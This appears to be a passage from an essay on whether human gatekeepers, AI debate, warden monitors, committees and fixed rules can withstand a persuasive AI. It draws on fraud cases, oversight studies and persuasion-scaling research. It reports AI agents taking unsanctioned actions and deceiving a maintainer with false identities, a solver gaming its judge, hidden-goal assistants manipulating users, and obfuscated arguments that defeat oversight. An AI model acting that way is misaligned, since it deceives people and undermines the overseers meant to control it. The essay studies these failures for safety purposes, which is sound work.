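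AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. About one in five of Mythos 5's 43 runs included at least one such action. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, so the results don't describe the products the public uses. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to think it had to go beyond its limits to solve the task, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone, or specifically told them not to. AISI can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agent understood that its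 targets were real. It would be less alarming if the agent took them for characters in a simulation, but its false identities would have misled Demir either way.

Human review stopped this attack when no technical barrier had, which supports keeping people in such decisions. But we can't tell from one case how reliable reviewers are, because even a reviewer who catches only one attack in ten will sometimes succeed. The maintainer also had help from a passer-by, who was on GitHub that week to improve his CV. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

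Whatever the two accounts typed, the evidence was in the code, and Demir could test it with tools the agent didn't control. Even that test carried some risk, since the agent briefly gained access to the isolated environment where he ran the code. A gatekeeper who wants to know whether a system will behave well after its release may have no equivalent evidence to test.

A more patient human attacker had done better a few years earlier. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful work to XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many Linux systems. The next year, other accounts, probably also false, complained that the maintainer was too slow and pressed him to share control. He eventually did, and in early 2024 Jia Tan released versions containing a hidden back door. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it only because logins on his machine were taking about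 half a second too long. Jia Tan had spent more than two years becoming a trusted colleague, while the agent in AISI's test kept up its effort for about a day and a half.

### Attachment without a plan

An AI can also influence people without any sign that it is trying to. In 2021 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, began testing a conversational model called LaMDA for discriminatory and hateful language. Its replies described a deep fear of being turned off, and he came to believe it was a person. Google's managers looked into the claim and rejected it. Lemoine found the model a lawyer, took his story to the *Washington Post* and published the conversations. Google suspended him in June 2022 for breaching confidentiality and dismissed him the following month.

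This is close to Billy Brown's 1998 prediction that an AI could win support by arguing that it is a person, except that nobody has shown that LaMDA wanted anything. LaMDA was also far weaker than today's models. Google had employed Lemoine to examine systems like this one, so he wasn't a naive member of the public. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA, and that it knew of nobody else who had reacted this way. So even an informed group may contain the occasional person who takes the system's side. Lemoine had no power to release LaMDA, so the case doesn't show what he would have done with that power.

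Attachment can also put pressure on an organisation. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days the company restored the model for paying customers. It withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026, despite more protests, and said that only about 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day.

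The first reversal resembles the scenario from 2001 in which a crowd of grateful people, not the AI itself, asks for the AI to be released. But some of the protesters just preferred GPT-4o's writing or had built their work around it, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to please them. The company also didn't believe that giving in would risk a catastrophe. Its second decision shows that an organisation can resist such pressure, at least once few people are left to apply it.

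*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, at least one of whom died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. The researchers recruited people who believed a chatbot had harmed them and excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so the study can show how these conversations develop but not how common they are. *DelusionEval* (2026) describes a growing clinical literature on psychiatric harm from prolonged chatbot use, some of which proposes that feedback loops worsen the harm.

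Developers can estimate how common these problems are because they can examine far more conversations. The table gives figures for ChatGPT from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and for Claude from *Who's in Charge?* (2026).

| Chatbot | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
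| ChatGPT | Weekly users with possible heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% |
| ChatGPT | Weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| Claude | Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| Claude | Conversations that showed such a distortion had happened | 0.048% |
| Claude | Conversations that showed a distortion of the user's actions | 0.018% |

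The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* estimates that the 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week. But the ChatGPT figures include signs of distress from any cause, and many of these people would have been ill even without a chatbot. OpenAI also warns that conditions this rare are hard to detect, and that small changes in method could change the estimates considerably.

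The Claude figures come closer to measuring influence. A rate of 0.018% is about one conversation in 5,600, roughly nine times the failure rate that a gatekeeper could tolerate over 500 conversations. The comparison is loose, because ordinary users aren't on guard and distorted actions can be much less serious than releasing a dangerous system. On the other hand, nobody had given the AI the goal of misleading users. People also tended to rate these conversations favourably, so a gatekeeper's satisfaction with a system would be poor evidence that it wasn't misleading them.

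### Impostors and people in positions of trust

For about a decade until 2004, a man telephoned restaurants and shops across the United States, posing as a police officer. He told managers that an employee had stolen something and directed them to detain and strip-search the employee. Police learned of about 70 such incidents in 30 states. In the best-known case, at a McDonald's in Kentucky, the caller got people who had never seen him to hold an 18-year-old worker captive for more than three hours. It ended after he tried to recruit a maintenance worker, who refused and said something was wrong.

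The caller could not search anyone over the telephone, just as text on a screen cannot press a key, and needed the managers to act. The managers had real authority over their employees and could have ended the call by hanging up, but the caller got them to misuse that authority by claiming a higher one and asking for one step at a time, much as the experimenter did in Milgram's obedience studies.

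Shan Hanes was chief executive of Heartland Tri-State Bank in Kansas when online fraudsters drew him into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Between May and July 2023 he sent them $47.1 million of the bank's money, and the bank failed. According to press accounts, he asked a customer to lend him $12 million to get the money back. The customer told him it was a scam and refused, but Hanes transferred more money anyway. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to more than 24 years in prison.

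Hanes's later transfers look like an extreme case of the escalating commitment that Staw studied. The bank had internal controls, but an official review found that his dominant position helped him override them.

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with AI-generated imitations that looked and sounded like the financial officer and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totalling about HK$200 million ($25 million) and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

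The Arup employee tried to check, but relied on a check that the fraudsters controlled. Demir's tests worked because the agent had no control over the result. Calling the financial officer on a number the company already held would have had the same advantage, and would have taken no special skill at spotting fake faces. An AI with access to a company's telephones and email could defeat that check too.

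Americans reported $20.877 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* (2026). The centre received 1,008,597 complaints, up from 859,532 the year before. Investment fraud, the kind that deceived Hanes, accounted for $8.6 billion of the losses, and criminals who compromise or imitate business email accounted for $3 billion. Romance and other confidence scams cost victims $929 million, and impersonation of government officials cost them $797.9 million.

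Older people lost the most. Those aged 60 or over filed about a fifth of the complaints but suffered 37% of the losses, according to CyberScoop (2026). HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* (2026) reports that 22,364 complaints, with losses of nearly $893 million, involved AI. That is about 2% of the complaints and 4% of the money, which suggests that most of this deception still works without AI. The true share could be higher, since a victim may not know that an AI wrote the messages.

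### What reported cases leave out

Cases like these can show that an outcome is possible and what sort of person it can happen to. Hanes's case shows that a senior professional with financial training can fall for a fraud, and the Arup employee's shows that being suspicious at the start isn't always enough. Neither shows how often such frauds succeed, because a manager who hangs up on a hoaxer or a finance worker who deletes a false message rarely makes the news. The telephone impostor's 70 known successes would be a 10% success rate if he made 700 calls but 1% if he made 7,000, and nobody knows which is closer.

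The role-played AI-box games have the same problem, and so do the FBI's totals, which omit every failed attempt as well as victims who are too ashamed to complain or never find out what happened. These omissions skew estimates of how often people give way in opposite directions, so the dollar totals can't be used to work out how likely any one person is to do so. The AISI incident is unusual because the laboratory kept a record of every run, so the public learned about an attempt that failed.

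Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or revealing a password. Employers who send their staff fake ones also know who doesn't respond. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Grant Ho and colleagues sent ten different fake emails over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. They randomly assigned employees to receive either no training or one of several kinds after clicking a link.

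On average, trained employees failed simulated phishing tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before. Most people spent a minute or less on the training page that appeared after they clicked a phishing link. Those who finished an interactive version were less likely to fail later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

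The choice of bait mattered much more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about updating their Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. About 10% of employees failed in the first month, and more than half had failed at least once by the eighth. If each email were independent, a 7% failure rate per email would be enough for more than half to fail at least once in ten emails. So an attacker who can keep trying, and can learn which message works, will succeed far more often than the average failure rate per email suggests.

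Clicking a link is a small lapse during a busy day, and a gatekeeper deciding whether to release a superintelligence would pay more attention. The study is therefore a better guide to minor decisions around a confined system, such as whether to open a file it has produced.

### Routine approval

Programmers now decide many times a day whether to let an AI act. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

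If nearly all the commands are safe, a careful user would approve nearly all of them, so a high approval rate isn't a failure in itself. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it would measure. During each session the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) rejected. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

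Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most of the requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little reason to fear the consequences, so someone protecting their own files might do better. But low stakes are a weaker explanation for the fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes didn't change during the session, and a gatekeeper could fail in the same way without hearing any argument.

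The automatic check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline as sessions grew longer. It is given the user's requests and the agent's next action, but Anthropic's engineers removed the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade it to make a bad decision. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone too far, the check missed 17%.

Approval fatigue is one part of a broader problem with supervising machines. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. They argue that supervision weakens the abilities it depends on, because people who rely on a system get less practice at the work and lose track of what the system is doing. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony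 of automation, in which a better machine leaves its operator less prepared for the rare moment when it fails. Some of Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's evidence about AI agents is still preliminary.

Experts also defer to machines. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions included no argument or emotional appeal. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for very experienced ones.

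But people don't approve everything an AI proposes. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans for a whole task, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users probably rejected some of those plans because they preferred a different approach, not because they saw danger. Still, the same users who approve almost all individual commands do object when they are asked less often and the consequences are easier to see.

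## Opposing arguments, advisers, committees and fixed rules

Most people in these experiments and cases judged alone, and much of what they knew came from whoever was trying to influence them. A laboratory could give its gatekeeper more help. A second AI could argue against the first or warn the gatekeeper about it, several people could share the decision, and a fixed rule could settle part of it in advance. Training people to avoid bias brings only modest gains, so the case for human judgement depends on some of these other supports working better.

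### Two AIs argue before a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game in which two equally capable AIs argue over a question before a human judge. Each AI gives an answer, then the two take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the AI that gave the most true and useful information. One side wins only if the other loses. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

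"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which a human judge asks two AIs, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport. The AIs don't have to list everything about both places, because each looks for the single objection most likely to win.

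A result from complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems need, suggests how much debate between AIs could help a judge. A judge who can do only quick calculations can answer only easy questions alone. If one AI gives the judge an answer with evidence, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. With two perfect debaters, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class thought to be far larger. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them would take longer than the age of the universe.

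Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can expose a lie. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She must also state how many are below 500 and how many are above. Her two figures must add up to 169, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to split that range the same way. After about ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Each doubling of the range adds only one round, so exposing a lie about the primes below a trillion would take about 40 rounds.

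The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge never makes a mistake, so Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy. Their one formal experiment also involved no people. Two programs, one of them lying, argued about which digit a hidden image showed by revealing six of its pixels to a judge, which was a simple image classifier. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw random pixels and 74.4% after a debate. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when the lying program had to commit to one false answer at the start. A gatekeeper could copy that rule by making each AI state its claim before the argument begins.

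The AIs also have to be real opponents. If both are copies of one unsafe system and both would benefit from its release, the copy assigned to argue against release may hold back its best objections. Irving and colleagues warn that two AIs could agree on a consistent set of lies if the game rewarded them jointly. Training them to beat each other is meant to prevent this, but a gatekeeper would have to trust that the training had worked.

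### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on tests with people as debaters and judges. The team found ways to counter several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater might make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. For AI debaters, the team's answer was to save a copy of the AI when it made the statement. The opponent could then question the copy, which wouldn't know how the debate had continued.

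Barnes and Christiano had no answer to obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing a few fatal errors that neither debater can locate. They illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is not prime, although nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without doing a calculation that nobody has managed.

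A judge could probably learn to distrust that trick, but Barnes and Christiano could construct similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if their answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They then support that claim with another chosen in the same way. After enough rounds, they are either defending something true or have made enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

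The honest debater can answer a long, flawed argument only by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound, and the judge can hardly tell the two cases apart. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws or would still hold with a few flaws in it. They thought many important decisions have no such argument. There is probably none for the claim that a superintelligence will stay safe after its release.

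Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) reduced the problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* by designing debates in which the honest side needs only a feasible amount of computing, even against an opponent that uses vastly more. Some conclusions remain difficult because an AI can reach them quickly by its own methods but can't easily justify them to a person. The version of the reasoning that a human could judge may be too long for the AI to produce (*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*). In 2025 the same three researchers proposed a protocol in which one AI breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, so the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw itself. The protocol requires arguments that small errors in those estimates can't overturn, and nobody knows how many important questions have such arguments.

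### What human judges gain from debate

In the first experiments with human judges, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. Longer debates worked better when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues asked judges for probabilities instead of verdicts, so that judges confused by a debate could express doubt instead of making a confident mistake. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues reported that human judges benefited substantially from debates between AIs that could see a text hidden from the judges.

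A debater who can read a text hidden from the judge knows more than the judge and can quote the text as proof. A superintelligence would also reason better than the judge, and there may be no quotation that settles the question. Two newer experiments come a little closer to this situation, because the debaters had no hidden story to quote and the judges already held opinions on the subject.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims about the disease were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known topics in science and technology, and made sure that about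 half the judges started with a false general belief about their topic. In both experiments, people first answered without help. They answered again after either following a debate or questioning a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer about half the time.

| Experiment | Help | Correct before help | Correct after help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
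| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate improved people's judgement both times, and a single adviser didn't. But the second improvement started from 57.6% accuracy, which isn't clearly better than chance with two possible answers and about 90 judges.

The average for the single adviser combines two large effects that cancel out. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, an adviser that argued for the truth raised accuracy from about 62% to 84%, while one that argued for a falsehood lowered it from about 61% to 37%. About half the people who started with the right answer gave it up when the adviser argued against it. A lone adviser's value therefore depends on how often it is honest, and on these figures, one that argued for the truth more than about 70% of the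 time would have beaten debate. But a gatekeeper who knew how often a confined system was honest would already have solved a large part of the problem.

A lone adviser may do more harm if it is more capable. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes 2024 research in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, so the judges became less accurate as the advisers improved.

Even with the better of the two debate results, a gatekeeper would release many unsafe systems. If 30 of 100 systems are safe, and the gatekeeper judges 70% of the safe ones and 70% of the unsafe ones correctly after a debate, they release 21 safe systems and 21 unsafe ones. They make 70 correct decisions, the same number as someone who refuses every system and so releases no unsafe ones.

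The gatekeeper could instead release a system only when very confident. Carro and colleagues found that judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges who saw a debate. Even so, a 25% error rate is far too high for an irreversible decision.

The AIs in these experiments were told to argue for a side. Developers also hope to train AIs by having them debate, which gives each side practice at influencing the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using mathematics problems and a weaker AI as the judge. One AI solved each problem and another criticised the solution. When the solver trained without a critic, it learned to convince the judge that wrong answers were right, much like the models in Wen and colleagues' study. Adding the critic kept the judge accurate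 for much longer.

This worked only because the researchers limited the criticism's length. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. A cap of up to 150 words prevented that, though it also kept the critic from explaining some points clearly. The judge was a machine, but people also seem to be swayed by a large volume of claims, so human judges might need the same protection.

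### A second AI that warns the judge

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested a simpler kind of help: a second AI, or "warden", that read a person's conversation with an AI assistant and privately warned the person when it detected manipulation. The warden couldn't block the assistant's messages or see the assistant's hidden reasoning, and the person could ignore its warnings.

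The 120 participants each made four decisions, such as which candidate to hire, which fund to invest in, or whether to let a programming assistant read and change their personal files. The assistant had a hidden goal in two of the decisions, such as getting them to hire the weaker candidate, and tried to help in the other two. Half of the experiment used a warden.

People made the choice that served the assistant's hidden goal in 65.4% of decisions without a warden and 30.4% with one. The reduction was 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the scenarios, but in the hiring scenario it was only 19 points and wasn't statistically significant. The study doesn't show how often people would have made the same choice without any assistant, so the assistant may not have caused all of the remaining 30.4%.

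The warden also raised false alarms. When the assistant was honest, people made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often with a warden than without one. In the hiring scenario, the warden often flagged an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths as an attempt to steer the choice. In the investment scenario, it flagged sensible advice about average returns as suspicious, which reinforced the fears of people already worried about the worst case. The harm wasn't always serious, since some people who refused an honest assistant access to a folder offered to send it the files it needed.

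The reductions of 35 points for dishonest assistants and 8.6 points for honest ones show that the warden helped people tell them apart. If it had only made people more cautious, the two reductions should have been about equal. Whether a warden is worth using depends on how common dishonest assistants are. If being misled is as bad as refusing good advice, a warden with these results is worthwhile only when more than about one assistant in five has a hidden goal. If being misled is 99 times as bad, one in 400 is enough.

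Someone has to vouch for the warden. Participants gave it an average trust rating of 3.9 out of 5, and a warden that favoured release could exploit that trust. A corrupted warden that deceives the gatekeeper is in effect the same trick as the false second identity in AISI's test. An honest warden can also be wrong, and a capable system might write its messages to reassure the warden as well as the person. Unlike Anthropic's automatic check, which never sees the agent's explanations, a warden has to read the persuasive messages.

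One answer is to use a warden that is weak enough for people to understand and test thoroughly. Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of simulated conversations in which an AI played the person making the decision. The dishonest assistants succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the assistant. The weak warden provided most of the benefit, though it was no more capable than the AI it protected. Its owners could also measure its error rate on conversations where they knew which assistants were dishonest. But the simulations used today's models, and a good record against them doesn't show how a warden would do against a superintelligence.

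Wachowiak and colleagues also couldn't tell why the warnings worked. People may have responded to the specific advice, to the alarm itself, or just to the presence of a warden. In the simulations, just telling the AI in the person's role to be sceptical worked fairly well, though several wardens did better. A laboratory that wants the cheapest protection should therefore compare a warden with a plain written warning before relying on the warden.

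### Several people deciding together

Suppose a gatekeeper wrongly approves 10% of unsafe systems. If three such gatekeepers must all agree before a release, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three approve an unsafe system is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, which is one hundredth of the rate for a single gatekeeper.

But errors are rarely independent. Suppose half of each person's errors come from a shared cause, such as a forged test result that fools everyone who reads it. That cause alone produces a unanimous false release 5% of the time. The other errors rarely coincide, so they raise the total only to about 5.01%. Adding members hardly helps, because they would all read the same forged result.

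Requiring unanimity also makes false refusals more common. Under the table's assumptions, each person wrongly refuses 10% of safe systems as well, and half of those errors also have a shared cause.

| Who must agree | False release, independent errors | False release, half shared | False refusal, independent errors | False refusal, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gatekeeper | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
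| Two of three | 2.8% | 5.8% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 5.0% | 27.1% | 19.2% |

Requiring a committee to be unanimous before release mainly makes it refuse more often. This is reasonable when a false release is much worse than a false refusal. Majority voting is better balanced, but it helps only if each member is right more than half the time. Rahman and colleagues' judges were right 37% of the time after hearing a dishonest adviser. If three people were each that accurate and their errors were independent, the majority would be right only about 31% of the time.

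Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a majority of several randomly chosen judges might do better than one, and Carro and colleagues later tested the idea. They took the separate answers of people who had read debates and combined them into group votes. The groups were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident members' votes counted for more. Individual judges in the same data were right 61.3% of the time, so nearly all of the benefit came from the debate. The experiment had only about 70 groups, too few to show whether voting adds anything.

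Discussion didn't help either. Groups of two to four people talked for up to ten minutes after reading the debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Groups do far better than this on logic puzzles, but questions about unfamiliar technology may not have answers that one member can demonstrate to the others.

Discussion can also turn separate errors into shared ones. Carro and colleagues saw this in panels of three copies of the same AI model. When the panel had to reach a consensus, members in the minority gave up their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for members of the majority. In panels where most members started with an accurate belief, the pressure to agree reduced accuracy from 92.6% to 81.9%. Panels of seven that mixed different models improved after discussion, but their members were also assigned different personalities, so the mix of models may not be the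 reason.

Adding AI members to a human committee may therefore add few independent opinions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 83 questions on which one AI judge had been confidently wrong. The median verdict of three other language models was the same wrong answer on 82 of them. These questions may have been unusually misleading, so the figure doesn't measure how often such models agree in general. But a dangerous system would presumably look for arguments that mislead everyone on the panel. AI judges also tend to make the more dangerous kind of mistake, which is approving a wrong answer. In 14 of the 20 combinations of models, tasks and procedures examined in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), at least 70% of the judges' errors were of this kind.

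Some shared causes of error are easy to remove. Members can vote in private before any discussion. One can work only from test results and never read the AI's messages, while another reads the log without talking to the AI. A third could come from an organisation that gains nothing from the release. But nobody knows how much of human gatekeepers' error would still be shared, and the difference between 0.1% and 5% depends almost entirely on that.

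### Waiting, short messages and rules fixed in advance

A gatekeeper can also change the conditions of the decision, most simply by forbidding anyone to release a system on the day they talk to it. Waiting several months might let most of the AI's effect on the gatekeeper's opinions fade, as happened in the persuasion experiments. Even a week's wait might have stopped SoundLogic from releasing the AI in his role-played game.

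Waiting protects a refusal at almost no risk, since the system stays where it is in the meantime. It helps a gatekeeper tell a safe system from an unsafe one only if somebody uses the time to find out more. Delay can also cause harm when the system offers something urgent, such as a treatment for people who are dying, and that gives an unsafe system a reason to invent emergencies.

Short messages limit what an AI can do with each one. Irving and colleagues accepted that a sufficiently strong AI might talk someone into doing something dangerous, but thought a single short sentence was unlikely to be enough. If the AI needs many short statements, the opposing AI has time to point out what is happening. In the open persuasion experiments, restricting an AI to the length and speed of human messages also removed its advantage over coached debaters.

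The number of messages matters as well as their length. Zeller (2026) points out in *How to Outsmart an AI* that a conversational system can change its tactics when an argument fails and keep looking for one that works. A gatekeeper who allows 50 words a day will still read more than 18,000 words in a year. A strict limit on the total number of words would prevent this, but it would restrict honest systems just as much. A safe system might need 5,000 words to explain a real proof of its safety, and a gatekeeper who reads only 50 of them will have to refuse it.

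A fixed rule makes some arguments irrelevant. A laboratory might decide not to release any system this year, whatever the system offers, or to release only systems that pass a particular test. Like Scott Alexander's policy on ancient history, such a rule means the gatekeeper doesn't have to find the flaw in a brilliant case for an exception. Colleagues can also enforce the rule, because they can tell whether the gatekeeper has broken it without knowing anything about the conversation.

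These advantages apply mostly to refusal. A rule can separate safe systems from unsafe ones only if the people writing it already know of a sign that safe systems show and unsafe ones can't imitate. If they know of one, the rule can do much of the gatekeeper's work. Otherwise, they can only write a rule that refuses every system or one that lets some unsafe systems through. Writing the rule early doesn't give them this knowledge, but it does stop the AI from influencing which sign they choose.

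Critics can object that a rule holds only if the people who can change it stand firm. An AI that can't persuade the gatekeeper to break a rule may persuade them that the rule is out of date or was never meant to cover this case. A ban on release, for example, doesn't explicitly cover running one small program that the system wrote. Senior people may also ignore the rules, as Shan Hanes did when he overrode his bank's controls. People who have benefited from the system might campaign for an exception without further encouragement from it.

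To make a fixed rule harder for a system to overturn, a laboratory can give the power to change it to people who never talk to the system, and delay any change by several months. Suppose an unsafe system has a 1% chance of winning over the gatekeeper and a 1% chance of winning over the people who control the rule. If these chances were independent, it would win over both one time in 10,000. But those people will probably hear the case for a change from the gatekeeper, who may by then be sincere, well informed and persuasive. Their errors then share a cause, as a committee's do, and the second barrier adds much less protection than that figure implies.

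A rule that nobody could ever change would avoid this problem, but it would also block good arguments for changing it. The people who wrote it might have been wrong about which systems are dangerous, or new tests might show that a release is safe. They should at least record their reasons, so that their successors can tell a real change in circumstances from a clever argument that the danger never existed. Their successors would still have to tell good arguments from bad ones, but they could do so slowly, with outside help and without the AI taking part.

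## Whether persuasive power keeps growing with intelligence

Researchers can test wardens, committees and waiting periods only against AI systems that already exist. Whether these safeguards would hold against a superintelligence depends partly on whether persuasive power keeps growing with intelligence, as the critics on the early mailing list assumed. In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman in general intelligence.

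"Superhuman persuasion" could mean persuading better than the best people do, or being able to talk almost anyone into almost anything. The experiments in which AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers support Altman's prediction in the first sense, at least for short text conversations between strangers. They provide little evidence about the second, which matters more to a gatekeeper. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review that Yoshua Bengio chaired, concluded in February 2026 that AI-written content can match human writing at changing beliefs. It also found that people were using AI to manipulate others, though not yet widely, and said this use may grow as systems improve.

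### Size, training and instructions

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 models of very different sizes. Each model wrote short messages on ten American political issues, and the researchers measured their effect on 25,982 adults. A model of average size shifted readers' views by 5.8 percentage points. Each tenfold increase in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, added about 2.9 points.

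On this logarithmic pattern, going from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters adds no more persuasive power than going from 1 billion to 10 billion, though it takes ten times as many extra parameters. The paper calls this "sharply diminishing returns". But a logarithmic curve has no upper limit, so persuasion would keep rising as long as developers kept multiplying the size of their models.

Hackenburg and colleagues found evidence for an actual ceiling when they examined why larger models were more persuasive. Larger models were more likely to write coherently, stay on topic and argue for the side they had been given. After adjusting for this, the researchers found that size made no significant difference to persuasiveness, and the largest models already had perfect scores on these basic skills. They therefore expected single written messages to become little more persuasive as models grew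 further. They hadn't trained any model to persuade, and they acknowledged that such training might raise the limit.

Their 2025 study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used conversations instead and measured each model's size by the computing power used to train it.

| Models compared | What grew tenfold | Gain in persuasion (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
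| 2024 study, written messages | Parameters | 2.9 | 1.5 to 4.3 |
| 2025 study, all models | Training computation | 1.6 | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| 2025 study, identical later training | Training computation | 1.8 | 1.4 to 2.3 |
| 2025 study, developers' own later training | Training computation | 0.3 | −1.2 to 1.9 |

At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase, adding 10 points would take about two million times as much computation. Across the interval for that estimate, the figure ranges from about 50,000 times to two billion times. If persuasion depended only on scale, nobody could afford to increase it much further, even if it had no ceiling.

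But other changes can make models more persuasive with much less computation. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. That is more than the predicted gain from 100 times the computation. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that the best combination of model, instructions, training and personal information could achieve 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination they tested.

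A superintelligence would presumably differ from today's models in more than size. The slopes in the table show how persuasiveness changes with computation, but nobody has measured how it changes with intelligence.

A newer comparison offers slight evidence that persuasiveness has grown between model generations. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested four models in August 2025 and four in November, with 19,145 participants in all. They compared the share of people who held the AI's position after talking to it with the share in a comparison group. In the first experiment, talking to an AI raised that share by 20.3 percentage points on an immigration policy, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. An earlier study involving some of the same researchers had found no significant difference between an older model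 and human persuasion. Chen and colleagues concluded that recent gains in general capability are driving a substantial increase in persuasiveness.

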